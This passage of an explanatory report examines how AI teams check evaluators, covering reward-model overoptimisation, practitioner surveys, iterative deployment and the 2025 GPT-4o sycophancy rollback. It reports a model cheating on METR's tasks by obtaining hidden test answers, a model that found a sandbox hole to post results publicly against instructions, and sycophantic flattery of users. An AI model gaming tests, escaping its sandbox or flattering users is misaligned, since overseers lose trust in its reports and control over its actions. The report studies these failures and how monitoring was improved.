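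Penalising distance from the base system prevented most of this damage. In the language-model task, the goal score was 16.4 for the base system, 9.2 after unrestrained training, and 16.8 or 16.9 with the best KL or χ² penalty. The difference between the two penalties is within the noise. In the longer simulated tasks, penalising differences in the situations the system reached helped more than penalising differences in its individual actions, because small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. The "goal" in the language-model task was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers did not train on it directly because a system trained hard enough on it could learn to exploit it too.

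### Experiments with newer reward models

Gao and colleagues' models are now several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

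Their main result is a limit on how high the goal gain can peak, which grows roughly as √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Raising K above log M brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. In the experiments, each proxy's best gain rose in line with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data brought a smaller improvement than the last. The fits explained 97–99% of the variation with clean preferences and about 95–96% when the researchers made a third of the preferences wrong. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people, as the older study did, and have yet to test the law with human preferences.

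Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers instead, which removes the doubt about the gold model. They took 32 answers to each prompt from existing data on mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, and examined 13 reward models on each task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of scores contained more correct answers than average. All six exceptions were in programming. In four of them, selection clearly did harm:

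| Reward model (programming task) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, a randomly chosen program was more likely to be correct than the one the reward model scored highest. Large size did not prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters. Light-tailed scores apparently did not prevent it either, because Starling-7B belongs to the same family as the model whose scores had looked harmless to Kwa and colleagues. Across the whole study, the spread of the top scores was useless for predicting which combinations would benefit from a limit on n. Labels on the top-scoring answers predicted this very well (AUC 0.98), and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well (0.97). A team with little money for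 labels can therefore learn something from the usual audit, although the audit does not show at which n accuracy starts to fall.

These four reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on code. In a test with mathematics problems and up to 256 answers, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline for any of four reward models given both the question and the answer. One declined when given only the answer, but its input format had also changed, which may have caused the decline.

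High scores from a reward model for the answers it ranks first are also not evidence that it is a good one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on up to 405 answers per prompt. The standard model scored its top answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's top answers lowest.

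Newer work supports several of the older findings. The proxy score keeps rising after the goal has stopped improving, more preference data raises the peak, and the early gain grows roughly with the square root of KL. Gui and colleagues found one reward model that was past its best at two draws and many that were still useful at 32, so the newer work does not support a single threshold at which every proxy turns harmful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless offers a rule of thumb that the reward model's errors dominate beyond about 64 to 256 draws. All of these experiments tested reward models, so a company that selects with a prompted judge has particular reason to plot its own curve.

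### When the scoring rule decides the result

An agent can also exploit an evaluator within a single attempt, without anyone choosing among its outputs. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. METR (2026) reports detecting cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, for instance, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

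METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on the choice.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

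METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Such long horizons would have been hard to measure with this suite anyway, since The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Some of that evidence came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's summary before publication. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

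METR believes that the prompts in its test set-up can influence the rate of cheating, so the rate may not be a fixed property of the model. The evaluation also does not show what in the model's training led to the cheating. A team with its own evaluator should decide how to score exploited attempts before seeing the results, and should also publish the figures under the other scoring rules. If it decides afterwards, it can pick the rule that gives the result it wants.

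### Pressure beyond the tested range

Suppose the invented company's test had gone well, with staff grades still rising at 64 drafts. That would support using up to 64 drafts on similar questions with the same assistant and judge, but not 1,000. A fault that affects one draft in 10,000 would appear among the 64 drafts for only 0.6% of questions, and a test with 200 questions would have a 28% chance of missing it. With 10,000 drafts per question, the fault would appear for 63% of questions.

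Extending the curve by eye or by formula doesn't solve this. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can establish that quality keeps rising beyond the size of the set. In one of their simulations, the errors had tails just heavy enough to guarantee that the winning answers would eventually be no better than average, yet the winners were still improving at 512 draws. Gao and colleagues predicted results successfully up to 60,000 draws, but this is evidence only about their models and doesn't show that extrapolation is reliable in general.

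A clean best-of-64 test provides even less assurance about training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and that both the peak and the decline came later, so a KL of 3.17 in best-of-n is not equivalent to the same KL in reinforcement learning. Training may also produce answers that would never appear among 64 drafts from the original assistant. If the company trains on the judge's scores, it has to save versions of the assistant during training, have staff grade fresh answers from each, and stop when the grades no longer rise with the score. It has to do the same if it repeatedly revises the instructions, using new questions for each check so that the staff grades don't become another target.

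## What keeps teams from checking their evaluators

The checks described so far need little beyond labels, arithmetic and staff time, yet many teams that build AI products probably don't run them. The evidence comes from interviews and surveys, which provide more information about how teams evaluate their products than about whether they check their evaluators.

### How teams evaluate in practice

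People still do much of the evaluating. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. It draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on such systems. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. They could choose more than one, and 74% relied on people to verify outputs, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Some may have been building one, since seven teams relied on expert review while they built test sets.

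Young companies often have little formal evaluation in place. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, nine relied on inspecting a small set of examples by hand, and three had structured test sets with automated scoring. When asked how confident they were that an update had improved their product, 17 (63%) reported low confidence and two reported none. The "high confidence" answer option seems to have mentioned an established evaluation system, so the survey can't show how many companies felt confident without one.

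*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The researchers interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, at organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most built products on other companies' models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries out the system and forms an impression. Only three used AI judges, so the study is more informative about evaluation in general than about how teams treat judges. It also relies on what people said they did, and the researchers recruited partly through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already cared about evaluation.

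An earlier study at Microsoft, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), found similar habits. The researchers interviewed 26 people who were adding language models to products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 practitioners. Fewer than 3% replied, and 182 of the 332 responses covered language-model components. The paper gives 76.6% for reliance on laborious manual testing, 46.5% for ad hoc choice of metrics and 36.3% for weak or inconsistent evaluation. These appear to be the shares of respondents who reported each problem. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the 76.6% as a share of effort and the 36.3% as the share of teams with proper evaluation, but neither description fits the original table.

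### How often teams skip the check

No study appears to have measured how often teams compare a proxy with goal labels before relying on it. The claim that they often skip this step is an inference from the missing test sets, the ad hoc metrics and the low confidence in updates, none of which proves it. A team whose staff approve every output has no proxy to check, and a team may distrust its evaluator because it has checked it.

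However, every team interviewed by Pan and colleagues that used a judge paired it with human review. In their survey, 39% of respondents combined a judge with human verification, which works out at 12 of the 16 who used a judge. At two of the interviewed teams, experts reviewed the answers on which the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of those on which it had high confidence. The random sample could reveal answers the judge wrongly passed if someone recorded the experts' verdicts and compared them with the judge's. The study does not report whether the teams did this, or whether they did it before relying on the judge.

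Developers of coding agents seem to prioritise evaluation. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers between February and May 2026, 15 of them at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 practitioners. Teams increasingly decided how to evaluate an agent early in its development, and some had dedicated staff for this. Yet setting up an evaluation early evidently doesn't tell a team whether it works, as 18 of the 20 interviewees described lacking a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good.

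Teams may be more likely to check their evaluators partially than not to check them. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) reports that people who use AI judges typically report how well the judge's scores correlate with a reference metric of their choice. This finding comes from a review of published work, so it may not apply to companies. The reference metric may itself be a proxy for the real goal, and a judge whose scores correlate highly with it can still give a badly wrong success rate.

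### No agreement on the goal

Nobody can assign goal labels until the team agrees on what a good output is. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, 10 of the 19 practitioners had trouble agreeing with coworkers on what an evaluation should achieve, and 13 found it hard to define what to measure or what counted as good. One who worked on legal software said the employer worried most about invented facts, the technical staff concentrated on the system's settings, and the vendor and the users each had other priorities.

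An employee at a maker of case-management software held a meeting to find out what everyone meant by quality. She found that the designers and product managers meant users' experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on *groundedness*, which is whether the customer's own documents support the answer. It was the measure that the product managers understood best and the group objected to least.

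Groundedness is worth measuring, but a grounded answer may not give the customer what they need. In the invented support company, 12 of the answers the judge wrongly passed quoted an old price or deadline. If the assistant took those details from an out-of-date document, the answers were fully grounded but wrong.

Using an AI judge makes it easy to leave disagreements about the goal unresolved. Human raters may ask what "solved" means, or give conflicting marks that force the team to discuss it. A language model will return a score for almost any instruction, however vague. Chehbouni and colleagues worry that AI judges reduce the "good friction" of defining and validating a measure carefully. This is plausible, but they have not measured whether teams with AI judges define their goals less carefully than teams with human raters.

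Using human raters does not guarantee a clear definition of quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers who study generated text agree little on what counts as human judgement or how to collect it. It also cites interviews in which practitioners were unclear about what expertise raters needed and confused quality criteria with the ways of measuring them. A team with these problems might label hundreds of outputs and still have no usable reference to check its evaluator against.

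### Costly labels and late outcomes

Even when the goal is clear, someone qualified has to judge answers against it. Labelling the invented company's 400 test answers at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. If each answer needed half an hour of a doctor's time, the same sample would take 200 hours. Pan and colleagues describe two teams that needed months to collect and label data. One automates the work clinicians do to get insurers' approval, and the other helps software engineers sort incidents. Labelling time is therefore a serious obstacle in specialist fields, but a weaker excuse where ordinary support staff can label an answer in minutes.

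Labels from one setting may also be of little use in another. One team in the same study builds voice agents for clients who each have their own tools and local style of dialogue, so a standard test set would not fit them all. The team relies on A/B tests and clients' feedback instead.

Model updates add to the work of auditing an evaluator because they can make an audit obsolete, and a team that expects to repeat an audit every few months has less reason to start one. Developers told Lyu and colleagues that a provider's new model version could make their product better or worse even though they had changed nothing themselves. If the evaluator runs on the same provider's models, the update may change it too. A Microsoft manager complained to Nahar and colleagues that after a change of model or prompt, "you have to go through everything again".

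Some goals depend on events that happen only after launch, so experts cannot label the outcomes beforehand. The insurance team learns about some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. In the Microsoft survey, 49.7% of respondents reported a mismatch between the measures they used before and after release. This result is more relevant to the gap between proxy and goal than most of the other survey results, but respondents may have reported the mismatch without measuring it.

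Outcomes that are slow to appear may also influence which products companies build. Among practitioners with deployed agents, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for using them, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may favour productivity because they can easily time a task from start to finish. But time saved is also a proxy, because an agent that fills in an insurance form in one minute saves time even if the form is wrong.

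### Metrics chosen for convenience

A team without goal labels is likely to use whatever score it already has. A developer told Lyu and colleagues that teams judge coding agents by existing tests because those tests are available, even though an agent's solution may be better than the tests allow. In the Microsoft survey, 31.2% of respondents reported relying on well-known metrics without considering whether they suited the product. A team that reuses a metric avoids the work of designing one, but it also skips the discussion in which someone might have asked what the metric leaves out.

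Other teams choose a metric because managers can follow it. A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that her team reported an F1 score because it was a single number. She thought that showing separately how many flagged items deserved a flag and how many bad items the system caught would not help people understand. She acknowledged that her audience did not necessarily know what an F1 score was.

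At the invented company, the four judges compared earlier all agreed with the staff on 84.5% of answers, and their F1 scores for recognising good answers were between 0.88 and 0.90. A manager who saw only the F1 scores would think the judges interchangeable, although their reported success rates differ by up to 31 percentage points.

Teams have good reason to want a simple number, because people who approve budgets and launches are unlikely to act on a table they can't read. But everyone may get used to the number before anyone has checked it. A team that has reported the same score for a year may also be reluctant to announce that it was wrong, although the interviews do not test this.

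Teams may also evaluate a system to win support for it. A designer of voice systems for cars said that, at an early stage, his team cared about user-centred evaluation only as far as it helped the project in the company's competition for funding. An evaluator might help with that whether it is accurate or scores the system too highly, so an audit that could lower the score is hard to justify to the people whose project depends on it. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 61 mostly academic practitioners that found a similar motive in research, where 77% evaluated systems mainly to report results in papers.

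### Work that nobody owns

Testing is a side task for developers at 19 of the 27 companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed. Five companies had dedicated testers, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release. A developer who spends a week labelling conversations loses a week of work on the features that managers asked for, and may find evidence that last month's improvement was not real.

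The work is also hard for others to see. A coding-agent developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that people spend a great deal of time building test environments, but the effort "is not visible" because it produces only a dataset and a score. An audit has the same problem, since a successful one may leave the score unchanged. Ten of the 19 practitioners in the study by van der Maden and colleagues had to campaign for evaluation inside their companies. Only six described documenting their methods and sharing them with colleagues, so the next team may have to start again.

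Giving the work to a separate group can leave a team relying on an evaluation it doesn't fully understand. An engineer at Microsoft said that another team owned the evaluation infrastructure and nobody on the engineer's own team fully understood it. The dashboard sometimes had no data for the previous two weeks, and someone had to find the owners and ask why.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners, mainly at major companies, to examine how a company's structure and culture support or hinder efforts to make AI systems more accountable. More recently, a developer of coding agents told Lyu and colleagues that everyone knew about the safety risks, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Both studies show that companies can neglect work they recognise as important. They support the point about evaluators only by analogy,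 because responsible AI and agent safety involve much more than checking a score.

It is also uncertain how much an owner would help. Lu and colleagues do not report whether the five companies with dedicated testers were among the seven that felt confident about updates. With so few companies, even a clear pattern would be weak evidence.

### Findings that change nothing

An audit can come too late to affect the decision to deploy. A data scientist at a large company told van der Maden and colleagues that when an evaluation finds faults near the end of development, the evaluators have no solution to offer, and the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." He added that the company is then stuck with known faults that nobody will ever invest in fixing.

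Suppose the invented company had announced version B before its staff labelled any of B's answers. When it learned that the ten-point gain did not exist, it would have had to choose between an embarrassing delay and a launch it could no longer justify. Had it learned this a month earlier, before the announcement, it would have revised B again. Managers who expect to launch regardless of the result also have little reason to pay for the labels.

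Even an early result may not show what to do. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the study calls the *results-actionability gap*. Some feedback describes an overall impression without identifying what to change. When a tester found a chatbot patronising, for instance, the team did not know whether to change its tone, persona or reply length. A precise score can be just as unhelpful, because its cause may be the prompt, the model, the retrieved documents or some combination.

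The company that had chosen groundedness faced this problem too. The employee who had organised the meeting asked what the company would do if the score came out at 0.5, and the best answer she got was that the team would monitor trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered. She feared the company might ignore results it didn't like.

These interviews are about evaluating products, but they also suggest why a team might not check its evaluator. If no score would change what the company does, the team has no practical reason to collect goal labels and find out whether the score is accurate. The evaluator may stay in use for years because no decision depends on it. This becomes a problem when somebody later uses the unchecked score to choose a version or train a model.

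Some of the same practitioners used their results to revise prompts or compare models, so the figure of 17 out of 19 doesn't mean that evaluation rarely leads to action. Choosing between two versions is also easier than repairing one, because the team doesn't have to know what causes the difference. The invented company, for example, can keep version A without finding out why B's long answers fail. An audit tied to such a choice therefore avoids much of the results-actionability gap.

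### Are informal checks good enough?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support them and make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. Their interviewees called the checks "irreplaceable" and used them to notice qualities that formal metrics missed. Practitioners also relied heavily on manual methods in the Microsoft study and in the earlier survey of mostly academic practitioners, so the habit is not confined to teams with few resources.

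The paper offers four explanations for why teams rely on vibe checks. Teams use general-purpose models for narrow purposes that public benchmarks do not cover. The outputs vary from run to run, and often there is no single correct answer. Familiar metrics give teams numbers but no clear next step, and new evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem worth. These are good reasons to distrust ready-made metrics, but they do not show that a developer's impressions are accurate. The study did not measure product quality, so its results cannot show whether teams that relied on vibe checks made good decisions. A widespread shortage of time could explain the habit equally well.

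The case for informal trials is strongest when the team still has to discover what matters. Shankar and colleagues found that people needed to see outputs before they could settle their criteria, and an informal trial lets them do this with little effort. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one person described working out what he liked and disliked about a model's stories and turning his reactions into written criteria. Another, who designed a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters and gave each result a mark in a large spreadsheet. She still described the method as based on vibes, but it had much of the structure of a labelled sample. If she had also marked the texts without knowing which prompt produced each one, her marks could have served as goal labels.

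Informal checks are much weaker for comparing versions. Suppose a new version of the invented assistant really solved 80% of problems instead of 70%, and an engineer judged 30 answers from each version without error. The old version would still look at least as good about 23% of the time. In practice the engineer would make mistakes and would probably know which version was new.

People also can't detect some failures just by reading the answers. In the invented company's test set, 19 of the 400 answers passed the judge even though they promised an action that never took place. Someone who reads 30 conversations has about a 77% chance of coming across at least one of these answers, but will see only a polite promise and miss the failure, as the judge did.

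Developers can also judge a system's output differently from its users, so it matters who reads it. In the study that defends vibe checks, the tester who found the chatbot patronising was a young Black woman, and the developers had not noticed anything wrong until she told them. The same study describes the reverse in trials of a voice system for cars. When the system did something only roughly related to the request, the engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted.

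The argument for informal checks also applies less well once a team hands decisions to an automated evaluator. When people read the outputs and choose a version themselves, their judgement directly affects the choice, even if it is unreliable. But when an evaluator scores 10,000 conversations and the team keeps the version with the higher score, an earlier impression that the assistant "feels right" is not evidence that the scores are right. The hope that customers will report what the team's own readers miss is a reason to learn from use, but it doesn't justify trusting the evaluator.

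## Shipping first and learning from deployment

Some developers prefer to release a system and fix the problems they see in use, rather than spend weeks checking an evaluator first. OpenAI calls its version of this *iterative deployment*. Developers have found failures this way that tests missed, but in April 2025 OpenAI launched a faulty model partly because of favourable results from a trial with real users.

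### The case for releasing early

A check before launch covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It believed it could not have learned this without real-world use. People also find new uses for a product. By 2025, many users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. Tests written in 2024 would probably have given such conversations little weight.

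A small team may also need to see outputs before it can define its goal. The practitioners whom Shankar and colleagues studied could not settle their criteria until they had done so, and Husain and Shankar tell developers to take their failure types from records of what the product did. Records of real use also give a better idea of how often a failure occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that traditional evaluation results may correlate poorly with a model's behaviour in use, partly because the test prompts do not represent what users send.

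Delay has drawbacks too. Suppose the invented support company handles 1,000 conversations a day and has a new version that really would solve 80% of problems instead of 70%. Each week of waiting leaves about 700 more problems unsolved. If the company can restore the old version within a day, a short trial may harm its customers less than a long audit would.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues more broadly that if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI adds that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

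The strongest recent example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI at first allowed only limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the task's documentation specified. Earlier models had given up at such barriers, and OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour.

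OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also added a monitor that assesses a whole run rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated the rest as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This evidence covers a short period and comes from the company itself, but a fixed set of tests would probably not have led to these repairs.

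Nolan (2025) collected objections to the approach in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought the company's statement put the burden of proof on the wrong side, so that developers would keep shipping unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

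Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. That condition is sensible, but developers can misjudge how much a change matters. OpenAI, for example, expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle".

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

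Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with users. The clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before launch, OpenAI had the following evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
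| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Launch evaluation for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its hands-on tests did not explicitly cover it. The company considered holding back the update because of a few testers' impressions, but launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

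The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. OpenAI called the faulty version "HH" internally. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had warned that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep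 conversations going and to validate the user.

OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics but does not mention return visits, so the reporting is the only source for how much return visits influenced the decision. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

### Why a bigger trial would not have helped

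Public use exposed the fault within three days, after the offline evaluations had missed it, and supporters of early release can cite this in their favour. But the A/B test also involved real people asking their own questions, and it had favoured the faulty version. One reason is that OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so the test partly checked the model against its own reward.

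With more users, the company would only have become more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the invented company compares version A, which solves 70% of problems, with version B, which solves 68.6%. Customers give a thumbs-up to 62% of A's answers and 65% of B's, which are long and friendly. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage in thumbs-up rate runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points. With 100,000 each, it runs from 2.6 to 3.4 points. The company would then be almost certain that customers prefer B, but still wouldn't know that B solves fewer problems.

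After the launch, OpenAI got a different kind of evidence from users, who complained openly and shared absurd examples, such as the chatbot's reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

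A milder form of the same fault went uncorrected for longer in public use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March called "GG", which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. GG had been in use for about a month, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

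Mental health crises among users were another possible harm, and even harder to see. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its monitoring would have missed many such crises. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had one during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, and the reporting can't establish what caused each crisis.

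An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people in difficulty may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a high rate of return visits is poor evidence that users are doing well.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

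In its May account, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its launch process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an extra "alpha" phase before launch.

OpenAI's A/B tests later measured sycophancy, which the metrics used in April had rewarded. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that in early A/B tests sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. It also includes a sycophancy evaluation on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better.

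However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which puts the score under optimisation pressure. The card reports that people agreed with its automated check of factual errors on 75% of claims, but gives no such comparison for sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against the obvious kind may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice. If that happened, user complaints would fall even though some sycophancy remained.

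Later documents show a wider range of checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed responses about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance during online experiments and found no increase in undesirable ones. OpenAI also planned to investigate why its offline and online results differed.

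The promise to take testers' doubts seriously is harder for outsiders to check. System cards cover only models that OpenAI released, so they can't show how often a tester's unease stopped a launch. OpenAI also planned the alpha phase only for some cases, so a launch without one would not break the promise.

### When use can stand in for an audit

These cases suggest five conditions for letting deployment replace a check made in advance:

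- **Failures are visible.** Users or records reveal that something went wrong.
- **They appear soon.** The evidence arrives before the team has extended the release to everyone.
- **The team can trace and reverse them.** It has to identify the change responsible and undo the consequences as well as the release. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method, and several later records on the benchmark cite it.
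- **They do little harm in the meantime.** A wrong delivery date is easier to tolerate than a wrong dose.
- **The team has an independent measure.** It must be able to recognise a failure without relying on the proxy under test.

A rough calculation shows how the first two conditions affect the harm. Let v be the share of failures that somebody notices and reports, r the number of conversations per day, f the share that fail, and D the number of days from a failure until the company has received the report and restored the old version. If the company acts on the first report,

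**expected failures before the fix = 1/v + r × f × D**

The first term is the average number of failures up to the first one that somebody notices. The second covers failures that happen while the problem is being reported and fixed.

Suppose a new version of the invented assistant falsely promises a refund in 2% of conversations, and seven days pass before a complaint arrives and the company reacts. The company can release the version to all customers, who together start 1,000 conversations a day, or to a random 5% of them.

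| Share of failures that customers report | Failures if everyone gets the new version | Failures if 5% get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 144 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 240 | 107 |

A small release greatly reduces the harm when customers report failures often but slowly. It helps much less when customers rarely notice the failures. In that case, the company would need 107 days on average to discover and fix the fault, and few teams run a small trial for that long. After two weeks, the trial would have produced about 14 false promises, and there is an 87% chance that customers would never report any of them. The company would probably take the lack of reports as a good result and extend the release.

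### A chatbot, a medical summariser and a safety evaluator

The conditions give different answers for three hypothetical systems.

| | Support chatbot | Medical summariser | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible? | Often, because customers complain | Often not, because readers can't see what a summary leaves out | Wrong rejections are, but wrong approvals may not be |
| Soon? | Days or weeks | Possibly months | Possibly only after a serious incident |
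| Traceable and reversible? | Usually | Difficult to trace, and the harm may be permanent | Often difficult |
| Little harm meanwhile? | For most questions | No | No |
| Independent measure | Payment records and repeat contacts | Clinicians who read the full record | Experts who try to get dangerous outputs past it |

The company could reasonably release the support chatbot and learn from its use, as long as it doesn't judge the result by the AI judge's marks or the thumbs-up rate alone. The company should make an exception for requests such as closing an account, where a mistake can be hard to undo.

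A medical summary that omits an allergy can read as smoothly as a complete one. Doctors may rate it on its clarity, and if a patient later has a reaction, people may not connect it to the summary. The developer therefore needs clinicians to compare summaries with full records before anyone relies on them. After this audit, deployment can still show which details doctors want.

Users will complain when a safety evaluator blocks their harmless requests, but those who get a dangerous request past it have every reason to keep quiet. If the developer relaxes the evaluator whenever users complain, it will therefore tend to become too lenient.

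OpenAI avoids part of this problem by starting with strict cyber safeguards. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. OpenAI accepts that this causes friction for harmless users, and plans to adjust the safeguards as it learns from real use. With a strict start, most errors are ones that users will report, but the developer can't tell from complaints how far it can safely relax the rules. OpenAI also had experts try to break through the safeguards, and it continues this testing after release.

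### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to a small group, evaluates it and then widens access. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019. It demonstrated the model to selected news outlets, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. Brundage, who was at OpenAI at the time, regards this as an early case of iterative deployment, and wrote on X that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. OpenAI later described the release as a product of its old belief that AI would advance in sudden jumps.

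OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview that the US government requested, in which a small group of trusted partners used the model before its general release. Trusted partners can report problems in detail and are unlikely to misuse the model, so their use of it is weak evidence of what the public will do.

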